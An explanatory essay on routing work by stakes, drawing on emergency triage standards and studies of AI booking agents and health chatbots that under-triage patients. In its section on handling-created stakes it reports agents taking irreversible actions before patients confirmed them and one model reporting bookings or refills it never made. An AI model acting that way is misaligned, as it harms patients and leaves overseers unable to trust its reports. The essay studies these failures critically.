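# Routing tasks by stakes when the stakes are not known in advance

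## What routing by stakes means

Routing by stakes means sorting incoming work by how much harm a mistake would cause, so that routine work goes to a cheap or junior handler and serious work goes to an expert. Suppose a clinic's booking assistant is an AI model that can search the calendar and change bookings, and the clinic wants anything medical to go to a nurse. A patient writes to the assistant: "Can I move my appointment to Thursday? My chest has been tight since this morning."

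A classifier at the front of the system sorts messages by intent: book, move, cancel, repeat a prescription, or ask a nurse. This message opens with a request to move an appointment and names a day, so the classifier labels it "move" with high confidence. The assistant offers a slot on Thursday at 10:20, the patient accepts it, and the conversation closes without anyone asking about the chest. The log records a completed booking.

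Most chest pain is not a sign of anything serious, according to *Chest pain*, an advice page from the NHS, the British public health service. The same page tells people to call 999, the emergency number, if they have sudden chest discomfort that does not go away, and other NHS advice says the same about chest pain that feels tight or squeezing. The patient may have strained a muscle or may be having a heart attack, and the patient's message does not show which.

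Emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand would put the two halves of this message near opposite ends of a five-step scale. *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023), from ACEM, the region's college of emergency doctors, puts chest pain that is likely cardiac in category 2, which means care within 10 minutes. Moderate chest pain that is probably not cardiac goes in category 3, within 30 minutes. Administrative requests, such as one for a medical certificate, go in category 5 and can wait 120 minutes. When a patient has several problems, the most urgent feature sets the category. The booking system instead labels the message by its request and treats the symptom as extra text.

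A *task* is one unit of incoming work, such as a message, a call, an insurance claim or a legal case. Its *stakes* are how much harm bad or late handling would cause. The *router* is the person, rule or model that decides who or what handles the task. At the clinic, the router is the intent classifier, but a receptionist with a list of warning signs would also be one. *Escalation* means passing a task to a more capable or more accountable handler, usually a person, and an *escalation trigger* is the condition that causes it. Some triggers apply when a task arrives, such as a rule that sends any message containing the word "chest" to the nurse. Others apply during handling, such as when the patient mentions shortness of breath while choosing an appointment slot.

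Stakes here are a property of the task itself, however it looks from outside. If the tightness comes from a strained muscle, moving the appointment did no harm and the task was low-stakes all along. A sensible clinic would still have escalated it, because at 9 in the morning the clinic has only fifteen words to go on, and they might matter.

### Difficulty, uncertainty and urgency

Much of the engineering work on routing between AI models sorts tasks by something other than stakes. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) surveys one family of methods that estimates how difficult a query is, for instance with a learned classifier and a threshold, and sends the hard ones, such as mathematics or sophisticated coding, to a stronger model. This is a reasonable way to save money, but an easy query can have high stakes. The right reply to the clinic message is a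 sentence or two telling the patient to ring 999, which any receptionist could write. Fitting a physiotherapy session around two hospital visits, a school run and an hourly bus is much harder, but the stakes are very low.

In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) list risk among the signals that routers combine. They call it "a policy decision about acceptable failure cost", whereas the other signals estimate difficulty. They write that most production systems implement risk as a hard override, sending medical, legal, financial and security queries to the strongest model regardless of the difficulty classifier's output.

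This seems half right. A clinic can set a policy on how much failure it will accept, but whether this patient is having a heart attack is a question of fact. An override can act only on a message that an earlier step has recognised as medical, and the clinic's intent classifier filed this one under bookings. The clinic could widen the override to cover everything its patients send, but it would then catch every routine appointment change as well as this message.

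Uncertainty is easy to mistake for stakes because engineers use it to decide when to escalate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys methods that route a query based on how unsure the model is. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes one such method. Five fine-tuned BERT-type models, which are small and need little compute, each assign probabilities to the possible intents of an utterance. The standard deviation across the five measures uncertainty, and only utterances with high uncertainty go to a large language model.

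A filter of this kind would probably leave the clinic message where it was. "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" is a clear request, and five classifiers would most likely give it the same, correct label. They would be confident about which intent the message expresses, but the danger lies in something the intent label doesn't cover. The reverse is just as common. A model may be quite unsure whether "Thursday" means this week or next, even though a wrong guess would only lead to one more message.

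Urgency is the part of the stakes that grows with delay. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), the Australian training manual for triage nurses, defines it as how quickly someone needs attention to prevent deterioration or further suffering. The manual distinguishes urgency from complexity (how much work it takes to find a solution) and severity (how badly the body's functions are disrupted), and notes that a patient with low urgency may still score high on the other two.

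A patient's request that the assistant cancel a follow-up visit about a biopsy is high-stakes but not very urgent. A nurse can look at it tomorrow, as long as the assistant does not cancel the visit tonight. A message about chest tightness cannot wait that long. Part of ACEM's reasoning for the ten-minute limit is that some treatments, such as clot-dissolving drugs, make a significant difference only if they begin within minutes of arrival. Routing an urgent task therefore involves deciding how soon someone must see it as well as who should handle it, because an escalation to the right nurse still fails if the nurse doesn't open it until the next morning.

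### Counting the errors

A router that sorts tasks by stakes can *under-triage*, treating a high-stakes task as low-stakes, or *over-triage*, treating a low-stakes task as high-stakes. Both terms come from emergency medicine. The Australian manual traces triage to the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s and the name to the French *trier*, to sort. *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (Turner and Shah, 2024) credits Larrey, a French military surgeon, with founding the modern system.

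To count the errors, someone has to compare the router's decision with what the task later proved to be. In *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system*, the researchers collapsed five colour-coded levels into "urgent" and "nonurgent" and checked each patient's level against whether an outcome followed that called for urgent care. Patients at a nonurgent level who had such an outcome counted as under-triaged, and patients at an urgent level who had none counted as over-triaged. The same table works for the clinic. The counts here are invented, for 10,000 messages of which 10 are high-stakes:

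| | Router escalates | Router does not escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 8 | 2 (under-triage) | 10 |
| Low-stakes messages | 200 (over-triage) | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All messages | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of high-stakes tasks that the router escalates, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of low-stakes tasks that it escalates, here 200 of 9,990, or about 2%. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming tasks that are high-stakes, here 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000.

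This router's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct, is 9,798 out of 10,000, or 98%. A router that never escalates anything would get all 9,990 low-stakes messages right and all 10 high-stakes ones wrong, for an accuracy of 99.9%. A clinic that judged its routers by accuracy would prefer the second, even though its sensitivity is zero. When critical tasks are this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the router handles routine ones.

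The base rate also affects how often the person receiving escalations finds a high-stakes message. The nurse in the table opens 208 messages to find 8 high-stakes ones, or 26 for each. If 1 message in 100 were high-stakes, about 2 in every 7 escalations would be too, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is a realistic figure depends on the channel and on which cases count as high-stakes. *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* covers 493,211 Spanish triage episodes from 2018 to 2023. Only 0.1% were assigned to the most urgent of five levels, even though these patients had all gone to an emergency department. The second level would also count as high-stakes on most definitions, so the base rate there is higher than 0.1%. For written messages, *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* found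 an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 threads between patients and their care teams at the VA, the American health service for veterans. That is about 4%, but the sample is so small that, even if the threads were a random draw, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 12%. A clinic that wants to know its own base rate would have to measure it.

A bad router can score well on average because critical failures are rare, and also because they tend to cluster. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but fails the remaining 1%, all of which are one type of question about medication interactions. If the expensive model is always right, sending everything to the cheap one meets a target of "99% of frontier quality" exactly. They suggest setting a separate quality floor for each segment of the traffic or, where the expensive model is mandatory,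 sending the whole segment to it. Both remedies work only for segments that someone has thought to define, and a segment such as "booking requests that also mention a symptom" is easier to identify after a failure than before one.

A router is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, but a calibrated router may still be unable to tell critical messages from the rest. For example, a router that gave every clinic message in the table a 0.1% chance of being critical would be perfectly calibrated on that stream, but it would not help find the ten critical messages.

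The two errors need not be equally acceptable. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage for trauma patients. But the Australian manual describes over-triage as a risk to the other patients in the queue, who wait longer behind someone who could have waited.

### Reading the stakes before handling the task

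Everything so far assumes that a router can tell a task's stakes from the task itself, before anyone has handled it. Many organisations go further and base their rules for patient messaging on the assumption that no urgent message will arrive, according to the study of the 70 threads. The VA tells its patients not to use messages for urgent matters, but three of those threads contained an urgent message anyway.

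The number of tasks sorted this way is growing fast. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in England submitted 8.3 million online consultations in October 2025, about three times the 2.7 million of two years earlier. The systems that receive them increasingly use AI to route patients before any clinician is involved. Since 1 October 2025, general practices in England have had to accept online requests from 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays. Two days before this requirement began, the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, warned in *GPs in England give Health Secretary 48 hours to avoid dispute* (2025) that online systems could not tell urgent queries from non-urgent ones.

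In the union's later *Survey of GP practices in England*, 70% of practices reported medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent ones that came in as routine. One doctor told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, about an online request that arrived at 6.25pm, five minutes before closing, from a patient who wrote that they were suicidal. The union was in dispute with the government over the change, but its survey is still decent evidence that the clinic's problem is widespread. Because the survey counts practices rather than messages, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs per thousand requests.

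Many online forms ask patients to label how urgent their messages are. Clinicians interviewed for *Insecure messaging* doubted that this is enough, because patients cannot always judge urgency. One described the sort of patient who mentions, as an afterthought, that they get chest pains every time they climb a flight of stairs. Such a patient would not tick a box marked "urgent" because they do not think the matter is urgent.

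A triage nurse has far more to go on than a booking assistant, because the nurse can see the patient, ask questions and take a pulse. Even so, ACEM's guidelines allow only two to five minutes for the assessment, state that it is not meant to produce a diagnosis, and treat the result as provisional. If the patient's condition changes during the wait, or new information affects the urgency, the nurse triages the patient again. If the patient has deteriorated into a more urgent category, the senior doctor in charge is told immediately. The Department of Health and Aged Care also tells nurses to know their department's policy on re-triage for patients who have waited longer than recommended. The clinic's booking system has no equivalent step, so nothing prompts anyone to reread the message once the patient accepts the Thursday slot.

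## Four ways the stakes of a task can be unknown

The clinic's booking system missed a symptom that the patient had written down, and a better classifier might have caught it. Another patient could be in just as much danger without having written anything for a classifier to catch. It helps to ask whether the fact that makes a task serious already exists when the task arrives. If it does, the text may contain it or leave it out. If it does not, it may come later from events in the patient's life or from the clinic's own reply. This gives four cases:

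| Case | When the task arrives | Message to the clinic | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | The text contains the sign, and the router misses it | "Can I move my appointment to Thursday? My chest has been tight since this morning." | A better classifier |
| Unstated | The text lacks the sign, but one question would reveal it | "Can I move my appointment to Thursday? I don't feel up to it today." (The patient's chest is tight.) | A question |
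| Emerging | The task is routine and becomes critical later | "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" (The patient is well at 9am, and the tightness starts at noon.) | Repeated reassessment |
| Created | The task is routine until a wrong or slow reply makes it serious | "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" (Today's appointment is a blood test to check the dose of a blood thinner. The assistant cancels it, finds Thursday full and books a slot three weeks away.) | Limits on what the handler may do |

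The last two messages are identical. They also match thousands of requests that stay routine throughout, so no classifier that reads only the text could tell them apart from those requests.

The table leaves out facts that are already true when a task arrives but that no question would reveal. A patient with a tight chest doesn't know whether they are having a heart attack. Only an examination could determine that, so the router has to act on the symptom alone.

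### Signs in the text that the router misses

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025) describes how the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, screens its post for signs that a claimant is vulnerable. The system reads about 25,000 "white mail" documents a day, loosely any post that is not one of the department's own forms. Software converts each scan to text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. The scanner then checks the text against eight themes, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug and alcohol misuse. Letters that match go on a daily list, which an analytics team assesses and passes to the staff who handle the claims or to specialist support teams. A person can open the original letter and decide whether to step in.

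DWP's scanner first checks each letter for vulnerability, and only the letters it does not flag go on to a second tool, which labels them by topic, such as a change of address. This order avoids the mistake of the clinic's classifier, which gives each message a single label. The scanner can flag a letter that reports a new address and mentions self-harm in its last line.

How often it does so is unclear. DWP tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. It reports that the model passed without failure, but it also used these documents to set the model's thresholds. Even if it had used separate documents, a scanner that missed one letter in ten would get 15 out of 15 right about a fifth of the time. After launch, staff reviewed the outputs daily and adjusted the thresholds further, but DWP gives no error rates. When asked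 in Parliament how effective the tool was, the junior minister Western (2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*) gave no figures and said that staff had widely adopted it because of its "positive impact on customer experience".

DWP does publish figures for a similar tool, in *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025). The tool covers about 2 million messages a month that claimants send through their online accounts for Universal Credit, a state benefit. It searches for particular words and phrases, weights them, and flags a message if the estimated probability that it is urgent passes a threshold. In 2024 it flagged 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. Staff still read the messages it does not flag, but do not prioritise them.

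The 79.7% sensitivity figure may be too high. The model learned from staff's manual flags, and staff flagged only messages containing certain keywords. An urgent message without a keyword therefore went into the training data as non-urgent, which taught the model to ignore urgent wording that the keywords missed. If DWP measured the 2024 figure against the same kind of labels, the model's true sensitivity is lower than 79.7%.

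Limits on what the handler may do would not help with unnoticed stakes. At the clinic, the harm came from nobody reading the other half of the message, not from moving the appointment. The same can happen with any form that has a narrow purpose. One practice in the BMA survey described patients using the sick-note form to report a serious decline in their mental health.

### Facts that one question would bring out

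Patients generally don't give all the necessary details in a first message, partly because they don't know which ones matter, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots. They hold things back in person too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices in which only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss.

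DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, followed 15,003 people aged 8 to 18 at a children's emergency department and found that screening more than doubled the detection of suicide risk compared with usual care. According to estimates in *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care*, between 4.6% and 11.6% of adults who come to emergency departments for non-psychiatric reasons report suicidal thoughts when staff ask. A classifier that read only the stated reason for the visit would have little chance of finding these patients.

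AI booking agents often fail to ask patients the questions that would show how urgent a request is. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools for managing appointments, prescriptions and telehealth visits, and ran each through 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. Two of the ten, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also graded all the conversations against criteria that clinicians helped develop. Every model passed on completing the patient's request in at least 93% of conversations, but pass rates for triage ranged from 32% to 88%, and agents often acted on administrative requests without any clinical screening. A clinic that monitored only completed bookings would see few problems even with the model that was worst at triage.

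In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) separately measured whether models ask for more information when they need it. They gave 11 models patients' descriptions of symptoms in stages, and asking was the right next step at 74 of the 269 stages. The models asked 19.0% of the time at those stages, and 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before they had the facts to justify it.

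A better classifier can still help by learning which messages tend to leave something out and suggesting when to ask, but it cannot supply the answer. The choice of question also matters. In *MedClarify* (2026), an AI system worked on medical cases from which the researchers had removed one type of information, such as test results or symptoms. It reached the right diagnosis more often when it chose follow-up questions by how much information they would yield than when it used a simpler rule.

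Questions don't reveal the stakes of a task when people have a reason to answer inaccurately. Doctors told HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, that some patients give inaccurate answers on online forms to get the outcome they want (*Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, 2024). Respondents to the BMA survey described patients who immediately changed their answers and resubmitted after software declined their urgent requests.

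When nobody can ask for missing details, the router can assume the highest reasonable stakes. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators marked patient messages that lacked important details, but still gave each one the most severe reasonable label. Chest pain of unclear severity, for example, went to urgent review by a clinician. This is safe for the patient, but the nurse has to open many more messages.

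### Stakes that arise after the task has arrived

If the tightness starts at noon, even a perfect classifier would find nothing at 9am, and the patient, if asked then, would truthfully say they felt fine. The clinic can catch the change only by looking at the task again. If the patient writes at 12:30 to ask whether Thursday's slot is at the main building and adds that they are a bit short of breath, the clinic has to reconsider a task that its system has already filed as a booking.

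Models do worse when a patient discloses information in stages than when they have the complete case. With the short instruction, the models that Hua and colleagues tested chose the right action in 73.9% of the public test cases when given everything the patient would eventually disclose, but they were right at every stage in only 34.9%. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a related weakness in simulated triage, where models kept relying on the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later information.

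Signs that the stakes are high can be spread across a conversation, so checking only the newest message can miss them. Peart and colleagues wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread throughout. One of the milder signs was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". Mental health support workers set the minimum acceptable reply, and their expectations hardly changed when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, so a large drop is not inevitable.

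Some of these facts may have existed from the start. A user who mentions poor sleep in message 16 may have slept badly all week, in which case the stakes were unstated rather than emerging. A router often cannot distinguish a new fact from a newly mentioned one using the conversation alone, but reassessment catches both. Reassessment fails if the clinic receives nothing further, as when a patient's chest tightens at noon and they never write back. The assistant can prepare for this by telling patients at 9am what to do if they get worse, which leaves the reassessment to them.

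### Stakes that the handling creates

The patient on the blood thinner only needed to move an appointment to a different day. The stakes of that request depend on what the handler is able to do. An assistant that can cancel bookings outright can do more damage than one that must hold the old slot until the patient accepts a new one. The clinic can therefore lower the stakes without learning anything more about the patient.

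Vatanparvar and colleagues found several ways agents turn a routine request into a problem. Some took irreversible actions before the patient had confirmed them, which led one simulated patient to ask, "Wait, did you actually send that?" Others confirmed the closest slot the scheduling tool offered without checking it against the time the patient wanted. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had done neither, so a patient who believed the report would have no reason to follow up.

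Requiring confirmation would prevent the first of these errors, and checking the system's own records would prevent the others. Restrictions do less to prevent delays. An assistant that must wait for a person's approval before every change will make fewer wrong changes, but the patient may miss the blood test while the request sits in a queue, so the clinic also needs a deadline.

### Examples that fit two cases

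Each of the four cases describes something a router lacks, and more than one can apply to the same task. HSSIB reports on a patient who told their practice online about a skin problem and a history of skin cancer. A doctor made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate at the time. While the patient waited, the problem got worse, and they sent a second request that didn't mention the history. Administrative staff assumed that the patient was already under follow-up and treated the request as routine. Two weeks later a doctor suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient later needed complex surgery. The stakes were emerging, because the condition had changed, and partly unstated, because the second request left out the history, which was available in the first request without asking the patient.

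A benefits letter that mentions self-harm in its last line is a clear case of unnoticed stakes if the router misses it. A last line such as "I can't go on like this" is harder to judge, because it might refer to the writer's debts or to their life. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) consulted ten mental-health experts in Singapore about such indirect language. The experts pointed to slang such as "barcode" for self-harm scars, which a classifier can learn, but they stressed asking a follow-up question when a single message left the situation uncertain.

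Suppose a customer asks a shop for an overdue £600 refund without mentioning that they will be evicted if they cannot pay the rent on Friday. The stakes are unstated, and the shop could find out by asking whether the customer needs the money by a certain date. The stakes are also partly created, because the shop's delay would leave the rent unpaid. If the shop paid every refund within two days, it would not need to ask.

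When a password reset is the first step of a fraud, asking the requester about it is useless because a fraudster will lie. The company can instead call the account holder on a number it already has. Handing over the account also creates the stakes, since the fraudster gains nothing until then. Blocking payments for a day after a reset would limit the loss even if nobody answers the call.

A software agent that deletes old test files may follow a link from the test folder into the live customer database. The link existed before the job began, and one check would have revealed it, so the stakes were unstated. But they were also created by the job, because the data would have been safe if nobody had done it. Denying the agent permission to delete live data protects the data whether or not the agent checks for the link.

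### Whether all four are one uncertainty

One could object that these are all ordinary uncertainty about a single expected loss. The router needs only the probability that the task is high-stakes, given the available information, and the loss from getting it wrong. If a missed case is as bad as 500 escalations, the router should escalate whenever the probability is above 1 in 500. The rule is the same whether the doubt comes from an unclear sentence, a missing fact or something that might happen tomorrow.

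For a single choice between escalating and not escalating, the objection is correct. But suppose two patients send messages that each have a 1% chance of being high-stakes. One writes that they don't feel up to coming in today. The other recently had heart surgery and feels well, but might get worse before Thursday. The rule sends both to the nurse. Yet a one-line question today would remove most of the doubt about the first patient but do little for the second, who needs a check tomorrow. The rule fits created stakes even less well, because the probability of harm depends on which handler the router chooses and what that handler may do.

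A router can still minimise a single expected cost if asking, waiting and restricting the handler are added to its list of options, each with its own cost. Putting a value on a question works this way. The designer can then use the four-way division to decide which options to add. The division also matters because a system may be good at one and bad at another. With the short instruction, the models in *CARE-Bench* recognised 75.8% of the stages that called for urgent care, but only 33.5% of those that called for a question.

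The numbers for each option also have to come from different data. To catch unnoticed stakes, a clinic needs old messages that people have read in full and labelled, including messages with no alarming keywords. Those archives are of little use for unstated stakes, because nobody asked the patients anything. The clinic would have to ask its question to a sample of patients whose messages looked routine and record their answers. For emerging stakes, it needs timestamped later messages and outcomes, linked to the original request. For created stakes, it needs a log of what the assistant did, in what order, and what happened to the patient afterwards.

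## What goes wrong when stakes are misjudged

The clinic's classifier failed because it did not account for the chest tightness. A more capable model would probably read the whole message, but even if it recognised the danger, it could still give advice that is not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot feature for health questions, made this kind of mistake in a widely reported test.

### Emergencies that got a doctor's appointment

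Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 areas of medicine (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood results, for a total of 60 cases. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. They settled on one correct level for half the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

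The team ran every case in 16 variants, for 960 responses in all. The variants combined four changes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. These are the results for the cases with a single correct level:

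| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Accuracy was lowest for the mildest and most serious cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such cases may be rare in the training data, which would pull answers towards the middle. Missing information also led to many more errors on mild cases. The chatbot sent 95.3% of patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor when it had only their symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it also had measurements.

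The 51.6% miss rate for emergencies comes from only two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 misses, 28 were in the asthma scenario. After a referee questioned the small sample, the team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. Across all six scenarios it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so neither rate is an estimate of the real-world one. The same referee noted that the 16 variants barely changed the answers, so 64 responses to two scenarios are much weaker evidence than responses to 64 different emergencies would be.

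In some of the missed cases, the chatbot's explanation identified the danger. The asthma patient had a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which one response described as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well". The same response then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Another response identified early or mild ketoacidosis and gave the same advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the chatbot recognises obvious emergencies but not those that depend on how an illness will progress. Both scenarios fit this explanation, but two are too few to establish it.

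The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped anyone find the errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and within a given case it did not predict which answers were right. Similarly, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency, so escalating responses with low stated confidence would have caught none of the 23.

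### How much the answer format matters

OpenAI objected to the test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the company built the tool for longer conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected real use to go no better, because patients' own messages are less complete and less orderly than the test cases, but they had no data from real use to check this.

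Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this dispute. They gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not among them. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
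|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text raised the measured rate of missed emergencies here, although OpenAI's objection would suggest that models do better when they can answer freely. Much of the rise may come from the scoring. Two of the models also acted as judges and converted each free-text answer into a letter based on its main recommendation. They scored every missed emergency as C. These answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to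 check or report.

Free text had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by the same team, which used their own asthma scenario. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 letter-choice runs and all 25 free-text runs. In the first version of their paper, which reported only this experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation corrects triage errors. They have since withdrawn that as a general claim.

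Experts also disagree about the correct answer for the asthma patient. The doctor who checked a sample of the scoring did not accept that the patient had to go to an emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines under which the patient's measurements indicate impending respiratory failure. If the doctor is right, most of the 33 misses were not errors. The guidelines seem more persuasive for the version with measurements, which the chatbot under-triaged in 13 of 16 responses. Given only the symptoms, the six newer models sent the patient to the emergency department in at most a third of runs in every format.

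The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use. But the conditional answers also carry a risk, because advice to go to hospital if a reading is high protects patients only if they can take the reading and act on it. If they reply to a booking assistant instead, their safety depends on someone noticing the reply.

The system tested ran on GPT-5-mini, and later models may do better. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. But a fact check might not have caught the asthma error, because the explanation described the warning sign correctly and the mistake was in the urgency.

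### Crisis banners that appeared inconsistently

ChatGPT Health also has an escalation trigger for suicide risk, a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the US. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios of patients with suicidal thoughts, again in two versions with 16 variants each. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results, which did not make the patient any safer.

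Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts are better evidence of inconsistency than of inversion. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had identified a suicide method, and in 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Each total comes from a single scenario, so changing one scenario could have reversed the order.

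An inconsistent trigger is a problem for anyone who relies on it. If a banner reliably missed one kind of message, a clinic could send those messages to a nurse, but it can't plan around a banner that disappears when a patient pastes in a normal blood test.

### What people leave out when they ask a chatbot

The ChatGPT Health cases gave the chatbot an organised account of the patient's symptoms and history. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public describe the case themselves, in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use anything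 they liked, and most of them chose a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group. They also identified a relevant condition less often than people who used search engines, who did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

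Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information. The chatbots also gave misleading or wrong information in some cases, and often mixed good and poor recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

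Small differences in wording could greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the chatbot told them to get immediate medical attention. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the chatbot suggested it might be a migraine and they should rest in a dark room.

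Communication explains only part of the problem, since the models on their own chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues' finding about test methods may hold for longer. They report that neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor simulated users predicted where real people would run into trouble. This is a reason to be cautious about any test with simulated patients, including Vatanparvar and colleagues' test of booking agents.

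### How often triage nurses misjudge patients

Nurses also make both kinds of error. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. Nurses had given each patient a level from I (most urgent) to V, and the researchers used hospital records to work out which level would have fitted the care that followed. For example, a patient at level III who later received a critical treatment counted as under-triaged, and a patient at level II or III who needed fewer than two types of resource, such as a scan or a blood test, counted as over-triaged.

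By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 176,131 visits (3.3%) and over-triaged 1,537,129 (28.9%). The 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most patients were not critically ill. Nurses identified 66% of the critically ill patients and missed about a third. This miss rate is more comparable than the 3.3% to the ChatGPT Health figure for emergencies, although a nurse in a real department and a chatbot with a written case face different tasks.

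The nurses also tended towards the middle, giving level III to 61.4% of patients. Nearly 12,000 of the under-triaged visits there involved concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients took insulin or another drug that can cause it. Some may have been stable when the nurse saw them and got worse later.

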